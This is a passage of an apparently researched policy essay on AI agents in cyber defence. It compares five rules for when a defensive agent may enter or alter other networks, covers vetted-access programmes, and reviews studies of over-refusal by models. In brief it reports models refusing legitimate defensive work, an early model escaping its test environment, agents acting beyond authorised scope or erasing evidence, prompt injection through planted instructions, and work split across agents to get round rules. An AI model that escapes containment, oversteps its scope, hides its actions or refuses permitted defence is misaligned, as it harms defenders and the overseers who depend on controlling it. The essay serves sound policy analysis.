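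Mistakes do more harm here than in a search for flaws. Disconnecting an infected computer is routine in an office, but if the computer controls a water pump, disconnecting it may cause the disruption the attacker wanted. That is a good reason to try such agents on test equipment first. Anthropic gave the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory access to Claude for research on protecting critical infrastructure. According to Anthropic, the laboratory supplied more realistic test systems than an AI company would have had.

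### A contest between attacking and defending agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI agents against each other to find out whether AI helps attack or defence more, which separate tests of each don't show. They used a game on the training site Hack The Box in which two teams receive identical, vulnerable Linux machines. Each team ran one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the opponent's address.

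The researchers ran 23 matches, so each rate in the table is a share of 46 team results.

| Measure of success | Teams that achieved it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out for the whole match | 7 | 15.2% |

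By the loosest standard, the defenders did better, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. But many defending agents broke something while they worked, often by changing remote-login settings unrelated to the flaw. When a defence counted only if every service kept running, the defenders' rate fell slightly below the attackers', and the difference was not statistically significant. When defenders also had to keep the opponent out, the attackers' lead grew to 13 percentage points, but that was not significant either.

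This doesn't prove that attack and defence are equal. With so few matches, attackers could still have a true lead of up to 22 points when services have to stay up, and up to 30 points by the strictest standard. A defender began with full control of the machine and succeeded by patching a single flaw, even if others stayed open, and 15 minutes is a short time for an attack with several steps. People sometimes had to step in and redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is also a much weaker model than Mythos. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested.

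The study still counts against the assumption that AI must favour attackers, and it shows where the defenders went wrong. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were won by capturing the opponent's files. The other eight went to the team that kept more of its services running. An agent that understood its own network better might avoid most of those outages, and it could learn how without entering anyone else's network.

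### Training an AI to attack its owner's systems

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defensive work alone is not enough. In their account, a sophisticated break-in used to take long expert work, so attackers saved it for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small targets, and each attempt costs so little that even a low success rate is profitable.

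They then argue that developers' safeguards won't prevent this. Filtering attack code out of the training data doesn't remove a model's ability to reason about software. Attackers can split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent, or retrain an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, until it stops refusing. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers will have capable agents, and build their own offensive agents to learn what the attackers' agents would do.

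The proposal would confine such agents to audited cyber ranges, which are networks built for practice. Developers would use what the agents learned there to train separate, defence-only agents. Companies have long paid people to attack their systems, and Zhuo and colleagues want to extend that practice to AI.

An AI would need offensive skill to do all of this, but it would not be intruding, because the owner has agreed to the attack. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) explains that Mythos acquired this skill as a by-product of getting better at reasoning and writing code, so developers would also find it hard to remove. On a standard task, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous leading model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

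However, offensive agents may not stay in the range. According to Data Protection Report, an early version of Mythos got out of its test environment and gained wider access to the internet. Lawrence mentions agents from leading AI companies that escaped oversight and hacked outside organisations. An agent that practises attacks could therefore commit a real intrusion without anyone ordering it.

A cyber range also can't reveal an adversary's plans. It can show which attacks would work on a power company, but not whether a particular Russian unit will try one next week. A state needs intelligence about the unit to get that warning, and collecting it may well mean entering the unit's network.

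### Organisations that patch too slowly

Better tools help only organisations that can act on what the tools find. Health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A hospital can't restart a scanner whenever it likes and may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update, so an AI that writes the patch in 45 minutes removes very little of that delay.

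The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion article, predicts that many systems will go unpatched, mainly because most organisations can't change their systems quickly enough, rather than because they lack money or access to good models. Another opinion article, War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, argues that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time.

Slow patching is a weakness, but intrusion is a poor remedy for much of it. War on the Rocks explains why, though it isn't trying to defend restraint. Persistent engagement assumes that the attackers are rival states, whose intrusions American counter-intrusions can hold in check, but models like Mythos could give similar power to almost anyone. A hospital with an unpatched server is exposed to everyone who has such a model. Cyber Command might disable one gang's tools, but it can't disable everyone's. The best case for intrusion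 here is that it could delay one known attacker while the hospital catches up on patching.

Large-scale patching also deprives intelligence agencies of access to foreign networks, according to The Cipher Brief, because companies repair flaws that governments have been using in secret. Home defence would therefore close some American routes into foreign networks as well as foreign routes into American ones. This would be a loss for a state that defends forward, but not for one that operates only on its own networks.

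Organisations that are slow to patch can protect themselves in ways that don't depend on any single patch. Anthropic's May report recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and logs complete enough to show what an intruder did. Small organisations often need help with these measures too. StateScoop reported that Anthropic has offered $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company also announced a $35 million fund for open-source software.

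The Cyber Mission will pair Anthropic's models and engineers with security companies such as Dragos to protect infrastructure, starting with a small group of providers. Johnson reports that Anthropic concedes critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". For example, credits for an AI model don't cover the cost of replacing an obsolete pump controller or hiring someone to install its updates.

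CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would typically lead in deciding how a model like Mythos could help infrastructure operators, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). But by April 2026 the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff and budget and proposed more cuts, and its nominee to run the agency had waited over a year for the Senate to act.

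### What crude refusals cost defenders

Defenders and attackers often ask an AI for the same thing. An analyst who finds a strange script on a hospital server needs to know what it does. A tester may want a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real before the hospital shuts down a system to fix it. A model that refuses anything resembling hacking can't help the analyst or the tester, while an attacker can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

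Anthropic's generally available models have filters that "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The company says it is still trying to reduce how often they block harmless coding. Users can still review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts with these models. The filters are more likely to block people who check whether an exploit works or test a system's defences with permission.

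*CyberSecEval 2*, a 2024 benchmark from Meta researchers, measures the problem with a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model rejects because they look dangerous. The researchers found that many models complied with borderline but harmless requests while rejecting most unsafe ones, so a developer can do better than a crude rule. But those models are now old, and the benchmark tested individual requests, not an agent that is blocked halfway through an emergency.

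The harm from an AI's refusal depends on when it happens. A programmer reviewing code can rephrase the request or ask a colleague, but a team trying to evict an intruder overnight may lose hours it can't spare. A rule that restricted only whose networks the AI could enter would prevent much of this harm, because the model could still explain and test attacks.

### Access for vetted defenders

The main remedy so far is to check who users are and loosen the filters for those who pass. Johnson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes. Anthropic expanded its programme on 6 October 2026 and divided it into three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

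| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can use it | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals, with no default limit on users | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
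| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation that tests its own systems must also confirm that somebody with authority over them approves each test in advance. Access normally covers only internal work, and a security firm needs separate permission to serve customers. No access level allows mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. Anthropic stores most participants' data to look for misuse. In effect, the programme gives defenders offensive skill on condition that they use it with permission. This is close to what Zhuo and colleagues want, although the programme covers live systems as well as practice networks.

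Vetting favours organisations that are already well run. Data Protection Report expected Glasswing's tight restrictions to mostly benefit organisations that already had strong security, and questioned how much of the benefit would reach those that most needed it. The October programme is more open, and a small water utility can apply for Defense Access. But the utility must already use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will need a phishing-resistant login. Some of the utilities most at risk may have nobody who can set this up.

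The number of defenders is also a problem. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Defense Access may reach many of them, but Anthropic warns that even after approval, its models and filters may still block work that a user's access level allows.

Defenders also come to depend on the supplier, which can restrict or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A European company that tests power grids might therefore need that government's cooperation to get the best tools for protecting its own country.

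Vetting also can't guarantee what an approved government team will do with the model. Stored data could help Anthropic notice if such a team used the model to break into foreign networks, but customers exempt from data storage can still use the programme.

Selective access also loses much of its value once attackers can get comparable models elsewhere. Until then, approved defenders have a head start, but it helps them only if they install their patches before attackers catch up.

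## Five possible rules for a defensive AI, tested on the cases

A supplier that wants its AI to defend networks without taking part in aggression has to decide which systems the AI may enter and what it may change in them. The five rules below run from a ban on all intrusion to a ban on little more than the use of force. Each rule after the first allows everything the previous one does, plus one more kind of action.

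1. The AI acts only on networks whose owner consents.
2. It also acts where a court or the host government authorises it.
3. It also enters other networks to observe, but alters nothing there.
4. It also disables systems that somebody is using in a current attack, if it can do so reversibly and without physical harm.
5. It also does anything below the use of force that a named official has approved.

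All five rules limit what the AI does to other people's machines. They allow it to study malware, explain attacks and write exploits for its owner's tests.

### An attack on a water utility

Suppose an intruder logs in to a Kansas water utility's network with an engineer's password and starts changing a pump's settings. The intruder connects through hacked home routers in Chile, which a hostile state's intelligence service controls from a server on that state's territory. The utility has called in a federal team, whose AI agent could block the routers' traffic, evict the intruder, inspect a router, clean it, enter the server, or wipe it.

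All five rules allow the agent to block and evict. To block the traffic, it sets the utility's firewall to reject connections from the Chilean addresses, but this may gain only a few minutes because the attacker can switch to other routers. To evict the intruder, it replaces the engineer's password, closes the remote connection and compares the pump controller's program with a clean copy. If the agent finds every way back in, it has ended the attack on this utility without leaving the utility's network. The other four acts serve different purposes, such as warning other victims or taking away the attacker's tools.

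Under Rule 1, the agent may inspect or clean a router only if the owner agrees. The household in Chile probably doesn't know its router is infected. But many home routers belong to the internet provider, which could agree for thousands of them at once, so the team would do better to call the provider than to write to each household.

Rule 2 adds the Chilean courts and government. Sekoia's clean-up of the PlugX malware shows how this can work across borders. The French company's researchers worried about the legal problems of deleting the malware from other people's computers, The Record reported. In April 2024 they instead invited governments to clean the machines on their own territory, which The Stack calls "sovereign disinfection". French judicial authorities started the operation, and Sekoia offered its method to other countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency, according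 to The Hacker News (2024). Sekoia built a website for this in a week. Officials logged in, looked at the infected machines in their country and chose which networks to clean, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* explains. Sekoia's server then sent the deletion command to the 5,539 matching addresses.

The legal work took much longer than the website. By late December 2024, eight months after its appeal, Sekoia had a legal framework for ten countries. A utility under attack can't wait that long, so Rule 2 would help in an emergency only if the United States and Chile had agreed on a procedure beforehand. Rule 2 would never help with the server, because the hostile state won't authorise anyone to enter it.

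Rule 3 would let the agent enter both the router and the server. The router might reveal the server's address, and the server might hold a list of other utilities the attackers had entered. Taken literally, though, a rule against altering anything forbids almost every visit, because a computer usually records each login. A workable version would allow that record but forbid installing software, changing accounts or deleting logs. The agent would then leave traces that a human spy would erase, so the hostile state would be more likely to discover it. The August 2026 order on private firms is looser, since its definition of surveillance covers some manipulation and temporary disruption.

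Rule 4 would also let the agent clean the router if it kept a copy of what it removed. The agent could suspend the program on the server that sends commands to the routers, but it could not wipe the server, because nobody could be sure of restoring everything.

Rule 4 depends heavily on what counts as a current attack. Once the agent has evicted the intruder in Kansas, the server is still a permitted target if it is attacking somebody else, but the agent might have to look inside the server to find out. Rule 4 also forbids disabling the server before it attacks anyone, which is the most valued operation in defend forward. A reversible change can still do permanent harm. If one of the Chilean routers connects a patient's emergency alarm, an hour offline could kill the patient, even if the agent restores everything afterwards.

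Japan has adopted a power similar to Rule 4. Since 1 October 2026, its police and armed forces have been able to enter servers and neutralise them to prevent attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The government first discusses each case, at its National Security Council if necessary, and an independent commission under Hiroko Kondo, a former high court chief, then gives final permission. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* explains that the law applies only when a rapid response is needed to prevent or limit a serious incident, and that it covers relay servers, which attackers use to pass on their traffic. Japan can therefore act earlier than Rule 4 would allow, before an attack has begun, but it needs an outside body to agree, whereas Rule 4 leaves the decision to the AI and its operator.

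Only Rule 5 would let the agent wipe the server, and an official would have to approve it first. The August order comes closest to this rule, because named officials approve each operation in writing and may not approve a use of force. But they could not approve this operation, since the programme covers criminal groups and the server belongs to a state. Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* notes the same gap for suspected Iranian attacks on water suppliers in 45 American municipalities. The utility couldn't strike back by itself either, because the order does not appear to authorise companies to "hack back" independently, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment Of Program For Private-Sector Participation In Cyber Operations* (2026). Cyber Command would have to carry out the operation under its own authority.

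| Act | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the routers' traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evict the intruder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect a router | If the owner agrees | If the owner or Chile agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean the router | If the owner agrees | If the owner or Chile agrees | If the owner or Chile agrees | Yes, if reversible | Yes, if reversible or approved |
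| Enter the server | No | No | Yes, to observe | Yes | Yes |
| Wipe the server | No | No | No | No | If approved |

Rule 3 lets an operator spy for reasons unrelated to defence, for instance by copying a foreign company's designs. Rule 5 also allows damage for such reasons. An official could approve deleting a newspaper's archive, since that falls below the use of force. Switching off the hostile state's water pumps for an hour in revenge might also be allowed, because governments disagree about whether disabling a system without breaking it is a use of force. A supplier that wanted a defensive AI would have to require under both rules that each operation help stop or prevent a particular attack.

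### The strictest rule that allows each real operation

The next table applies the rules to the operations covered so far. It also shows what an AI could do under a plain ban on intrusion and under a plain ban on aggression as UN General Assembly resolution 3314 defines it.

| Operation | Strictest rule that allows it | Under a ban on intrusion | Under a ban on aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt forward missions | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
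| NSA tests of its own systems with Mythos | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Microsoft's action against TrickBot | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| FBI clean-ups of American routers and servers | 2 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities | 3, for most of it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Private firms' operations under the August order | 3 for much of the surveillance, 4 or 5 for effects | Forbidden | Allowed |
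| Cyber Command's disruption of TrickBot | 4, for most of it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Cutting off the Russian troll farm | 4 or 5, depending on the damage | Depends on the method | Allowed |
| Deleting Islamic State files on commercial servers | 5 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Reported American code in Russia's grid | 5 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Cyber support for the raid on Maduro | 5 if judged apart from the raid, otherwise none | Depends on the method | Forbidden, if the raid was aggression |

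Some of these entries are debatable. Cyber Command's disruption of TrickBot fits Rule 4 because criminals were using the botnet at the time and the update only disconnected infected machines. The gang soon recovered most of them, but the millions of false records in its database would have been harder to undo. The troll farm is a closer call, since a company that posts propaganda is not attacking a computer system. If the supplier counted an influence campaign as an attack, Rule 4 would allow the AI to cut the office's connection but not to wipe its drives, which the Russian side said the Americans did. The table leaves out the use of Mythos against foreign networks because no official has confirmed an intrusion.

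Rule 3 gives the most uncomfortable result. Volt Typhoon mostly copied passwords and plans from the American utilities and left everything running. An AI under Rule 3 could have done nearly all of that, as long as it didn't tamper with the logs. This cautious-sounding rule would permit the access that American agencies consider preparation for wartime disruption.

A supplier could narrow Rule 3 to machines that attackers already control or use. The agent could still enter the Chilean router and the hostile server, but not a power company that nobody was using to attack anyone. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that AI agents always refuse offensive security work against government, healthcare, power grids and transport, always accept it against obvious practice targets, and decide the rest by context. This would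 keep an agent out of Russia's grid, but also out of the government-owned server in the water utility example. If the refusal applied even when the owner agreed, a hospital could not use the agent to test its own defences.

### Refusing aggression and refusing intrusion

A ban on aggression would allow ten of the 11 entries in the table. A ban on intrusion would clearly allow three and clearly forbid six. The two bans therefore have very different consequences for a state, but people who object that restraint puts a state at a unilateral disadvantage often treat them as the same.

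The most developed version of the objection is that a state would miss too much if it couldn't look inside its rivals' networks. That counts against Rules 1 and 2, but not against a ban on aggression, which would still let an AI enter those networks every day, copy the attackers' tools and wipe their servers. To show that this ban weakens a state's defences, a critic would need an example of a necessary defence that amounts to armed force, and none of the operations in the table is one. The raid on Maduro came closest to aggression, but it wasn't a defence against hackers.

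Supporters of restraint can make the same mistake in the other direction. If a company promises that its AI will not take part in aggression, the AI could keep that promise and still do nearly everything that American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing inside American utilities, even though the promise may sound as if it rules out breaking into anything.

The debate over Japan's law shows how easily people confuse the two. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025), from a publication close to the Japanese Communist Party, argued that neutralising a server abroad could count as a pre-emptive act of war. A senior government figure, who approved of the new power, told the broadcaster TV Asahi that it was the cyberspace equivalent of being able to strike enemy bases. Both comparisons seem exaggerated for an operation that stops one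 server from sending commands. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* reports that the government justified the law partly by pointing to comparable powers in Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States.

An operation that is not aggression may still be illegal. Mondaq warned companies in August that many of the intrusions being considered under the new American programme remain unlawful in the United States and around the world. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy told TechCrunch that Americans who take part could "easily be classified as non-uniformed combatants" when they travel abroad. A supplier that bans only aggression would still have to decide whether its AI may break other countries' ordinary criminal laws, as every foreign intelligence service does.

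A ban on aggression might be easier for a model to follow, at least when a request is blatant. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 requests to help violate the laws of war, for instance by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests. This evidence is indirect, because those laws govern how states fight, not whether they may start fighting. *The Law-Following AI Framework* also warns that such refusals may not last through long exchanges or when an AI works with little supervision. Requests in cyber operations are also seldom so blatant. For example, a request to renew a password on a foreign server is not obviously aggressive.

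### Location, consent and authority

Each of the five rules depends on facts that the AI usually has to take from somebody else. Rule 2 depends on which country a machine is in, because that decides whose court or government can authorise an operation. An internet address gives only an estimate of the location, and a router that appears to be the end of the trail may be passing traffic on to another country. Rule 1 depends on who owns the machine and whether the person who consented had the right to. If the federal team tells the AI that the Chilean provider has consented, the AI can't easily check with the provider.

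Jones and colleagues tested how well AI agents use the clues they do have. They ran eight models five times each on 20 tasks that asked for a security test of what looked like a website in government, healthcare, power or transport. They had inserted their own vulnerable pages into these real sites. A careful agent would have looked at the site, recognised that it was real and refused, which happened in 18 of the 800 runs. Six of the models refused in 5 percent of their runs or less, while GPT-5.2 refused in 62 percent.

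Disguising a real website as a practice system made the models' judgment much worse. When questioned afterwards, no model recognised the disguised sites as real in more than 15 percent of cases. But recognising the target did not ensure a refusal. In a harder test with undisguised websites, the models recognised 44 to 98 percent of them as real and nearly always went ahead. That test asked only for reconnaissance and a plan, which may partly explain the result. The models Jones and colleagues tested are no longer the newest, and the study covered only websites.

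In the harder test, 69 percent of the models' explanations mentioned a defensive purpose, although the request had not given one. Models may invent reasons afterwards, so this doesn't prove that they believed the work was defensive. It does suggest that, under a rule about defence, an operator might not need to lie about the purpose, because the model may assume a defensive one.

Earlier models had the opposite problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made to three models while defending networks in an American competition. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, including 43.8 percent of those about making systems harder to attack. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, and 11.6 percent of the rest. Removing the mention of permission from the first group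 lowered its refusal rate to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them.

The models in that study date from 2024, and the researchers sorted the requests by keywords, so the exact figures may not apply today. But some models still over-refuse. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that after a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the first model it chose refused to help investigate, and the company switched to an open-weight model. The investigation involved only Hugging Face's own systems, so even Rule 1 would have allowed it.

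Together these studies suggest that a claim of permission can persuade some models too easily and make others suspicious, even though it is weak evidence either way. Asking to see documents doesn't solve the problem because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people can forge them. It would be safer to have separate software check a digital signature before the agent can connect to anything. That could work well for an American official under Rule 5, since the government can give the official a signing key, but a household in Chile has no such key.

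Even a genuine signature can show only that the official approved an operation against a particular server, not that the server belongs to the attacker, that Chile has agreed or that the official had the legal power to decide. Governments disagree on these points when it comes to defend forward.

Two American directives from June 2026, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes them, leave people to decide whether an AI should question an official's approval. The paper reports that Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents". Three days later, a presidential memorandum on national security required any AI the security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law. An agency could read "controllable" as a reason to reject an AI that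 questions an official's approval. A supplier could answer that an AI which accepts every approval can't be relied on to stay within the law.

### Harmless-looking tasks and reused access

An operator can also get around a rule by dividing the work among several agents. In the water utility example, a team under Rule 1 could ask one agent to list the software the hostile server appears to run, a second to find flaws in a copy of that software, and a third to write a test that proves one of the flaws is real. A person would then run the test against the server. Together, the agents would have done most of the work of an intrusion, though none of them would have entered a network without consent.

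This needn't involve deception, since large organisations normally divide work this way. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command gives each of its AI agents the same work role as a human specialist. An agent that analyses networks may therefore never see what the agent responsible for exploitation does with its findings. To apply a rule to the whole operation, the supplier would need a mission label on every task and a separate check on what the tasks do together. Secrecy makes that difficult, and the operator could use another company's model for the step that would reveal the mission.

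*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that when agents create other agents, investigators can trace the person responsible for the chain only if each agent is registered from the moment it exists. Otherwise, an organisation that admits only registered agents has to turn away the helpers its own agents have created or let them in unregistered. Registration would show who started the chain, but not whether the goal was defensive.

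Rule 3 also carries the risk, as in the power grid cases, that somebody later uses access gained for observation to destroy something. If the agent enters the hostile server to find the names of other victims, the supplier could require it to report the names without handing over the password it used, and to close its access after the search. These limits would make later misuse harder but not impossible, since the team would still know how the agent got in. Closing the access would also end the early warning that was the best reason for entering.

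An agent may depart from its orders even when its operator follows the rule. Tests in 2026 found models acting outside their authorised scope. An adversary can also try to redirect an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website containing instructions for a visiting agent to attack another site. An agent under Rule 1 could also encounter planted instructions, in an email or a malware sample, but the risk is greater under Rule 3 because the agent enters computers that the adversary controls, where any file could contain them.

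### Logs, human approval and narrow deployment

A log of every command is useful mainly after the event, and it can't bring back a wiped server. Investigators could compare the commands with the approval, find out whether the agent entered the wrong router and see how separate tasks fitted together. The log should record what the agent did rather than rely on its own account, since Happe and colleagues warn that a model may make up a justification for something it has already done. They also cite a report of advanced models erasing evidence, so the log needs to be stored where the agent can't change it. On a classified network, the people who read the log may work for the official who ordered the operation, and the supplier may never see it.

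Human approval stops a different set of mistakes. A person who knows the utility may notice that the agent is about to disconnect a working pump, or that an address on its list belongs to a clinic. But Happe and colleagues point out that approval protects against accidents, not against people who intend harm, because they will approve the attack. Requiring a commander to approve each command won't stop that commander from turning an observation mission into a destructive one. An independent body like the Japanese commission offers better protection, provided it receives accurate information and has time to consider it.

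An agent's speed makes its work hard for people to approve properly, even when everyone acts in good faith. Ceder reported that Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If a person checked that work as thoroughly as they would have done it themselves, they would lose most of the time saved. A quick check might let a mistake through because people tend to trust an agent that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. Eubank's command has a governance board that decides which tasks agents may eventually do without supervision.

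Armies may respond by approving limits in advance instead of individual commands. MeriTalk reported that the Army wants agents in its Griffin project to respond to intruders by themselves "within prescribed parameters". This is reasonable on the Army's own network, where the owner has consented and the parameters can list the machines. It is much riskier under Rule 4, where the agent would have to decide in seconds whether a stranger's router is part of a current attack. The August order still requires officials to review each operation, but the White House also told the centre that runs the programme to use automation to streamline it wherever appropriate. If software summarises the evidence for the officials, they may approve operations based on its interpretation without looking closely themselves.

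Narrow deployment means giving the agent passwords and connections only for the systems it needs. It is the best of these controls for Rule 1, because a firewall can confine the agent to the Kansas utility's network, so the agent doesn't have to judge who owns what. The agent could still block traffic and evict the intruder. Under Rule 2, the team could add individual routers to the agent's access once the Chilean authorities had approved them. Rules 3 to 5 are harder to enforce this way, since the team often won't know which machines the agent needs to enter until the agent has started looking.

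Confinement doesn't control what people do with the agent's work, so in the divided operation someone could still carry the exploit out of the building on a memory stick. Confinement also needs to be retested whenever the model changes. Happe and colleagues describe a tool whose safeguards work until somebody replaces its model with a more capable one, which gets past them. A government that keeps a tool for years and upgrades its model every few months would face that risk with each upgrade.

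## Whether restraint costs more in cyberspace than elsewhere

Any state that limits its own AI risks losing to rivals that don't. The argument that this risk is greatest in cyberspace starts from the belief that attack is the best defence there. General Mark Milley told senators considering him for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2019 that in cyberspace "a good offense is critical, and that is the best defense" (Healey and Caudill, 2020, *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*). Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, has said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain" (Healey and Snyder, 2026, *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*). The former official who likened giving up Claude Mythos to unilateral disarmament was applying much the same belief to AI.

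Since a ban on aggression would rule out so little of defend forward, the objection has real force only against a ban on intrusion. It needs four premises:

1. Defence needs intrusion.
2. Rivals will not hold back.
3. AI makes operations so fast that human operators can't replace an AI that refuses.
4. Rivals can't see the restraint, so they won't reward it.

A state would lose nothing by the ban if it could defend itself without intrusion, and little if its human operators could do the intruding. How much danger the state faces and whether it gets anything in return for restraint depend on how its rivals behave.

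### Whether defence needs intrusion

The 2018 operation against the Russian troll farm is still the best public example of an intrusion that may have protected something important. A Lawfare article argued soon afterwards that the operation seemed to have reduced the risk to that year's elections with "no apparent blowback". The article quoted Jason Healey, a Columbia scholar who usually criticizes the doctrine, as saying that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you". But Russia may have held back that year for its own reasons.

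Intrusion is also easier to justify against attackers whom no friendly court can reach. In February 2025 Australia's signals intelligence agency and federal police acted against Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals. It had hosted data stolen from the health insurer Medibank, and the LockBit ransomware gang used its equipment. An Australian judge could not have forced a company in Russia to delete anything. However, The Strategist reports that Dutch police also seized Zservers equipment in Amsterdam, so ordinary legal channels could handle at least part of the work.

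In *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, persistence theorists suggested that the discovery of the wiper in Ukraine's railway network might be the first report of a cyber activity that directly saved lives. But the Americans were in Ukraine by invitation, so the example doesn't show that defence needs intrusion.

Defenders can also limit the damage after an attack succeeds. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes how Russian hackers switched off a substation near Kyiv in December 2016, cutting enough power to supply about 600,000 households. The grid company had learned from a similar attack a year earlier. It switched to manual control and restored all the power within 75 minutes, without anyone having to enter a Russian network.

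Someone with access to the hackers' network might have warned the company beforehand, which would have been better still. Early warning is probably the most valuable thing intrusion offers, and it is hard to get any other way. But there are few publicly known cases in which intrusion was the only way to prevent serious harm.

### Whether forward operations reduce attacks

Persistence theory predicts that cyberspace will grow more stable as rivals learn each other's limits. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) argued that the United States could shape those limits by taking part in the competition. It is difficult to say how much stability should follow, or how soon.

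Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder propose judging the doctrine by whether hostile states carry out fewer or less severe attacks. After eight years, they see no obvious reduction in number or severity. They note that Cyber Command's annual statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which an adversary backed down. They allow that secret operations may have stopped particular campaigns, but they don't count that as the stability the command promised.

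Their essay gives no count of attacks before and after 2018, and a count alone would not show whether the American operations reduced them. Far more of the economy is online than in 2018, and attackers have better tools, so attacks might have grown even faster without the operations. In 2018, Healey asked Cyber Command to say how long its approach would take and what would count as failure. Answers would at least have given outsiders a way to check the results.

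There are better numbers on police operations against booters, websites that flood a target with junk traffic for a fee. From December 2022, police in several countries seized many of these sites in two waves and set up fake ones to unsettle customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and Kristoff, 2025) measured the results with web traffic, millions of attack records and messages from criminal forums. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most. Booters are businesses, so a Russian or Chinese intelligence unit might recover faster or slower. No comparable public measurement exists for any Cyber Command operation.

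Maschmeyer argues that hacking often disappoints the states that use it because an operation can rarely be fast, powerful and well controlled at once. Hackers must stay hidden inside a system that somebody else designed, he says, and improving one quality usually weakens the other two. He tested this on five disruptive Russian operations in Ukraine, using interviews there, leaked documents and forensic reports.

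Two of the five operations show the trade-off. Russian military hackers prepared NotPetya, malware that destroyed data, in about six months. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cut the country's economic output by about 0.5 percent, but it spread out of control to 65 countries, including Russia. For the next operation, BadRabbit, the same group reused much of the code and added controls. Preparation took 12 months, and the malware reached only about 200 targets, most of them in Russia. Maschmeyer concludes that none of the five operations measurably advanced Russia's political goals.

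Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that this assessment leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Defend forward often has a modest goal, such as keeping one group of hackers busy for a few days. Maschmeyer's theory allows that such operations can achieve this, but it gives reason to doubt that they will change what Russia or China wants. The theory is based on one country's attacks against one neighbour.

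### Whether they provoke escalation

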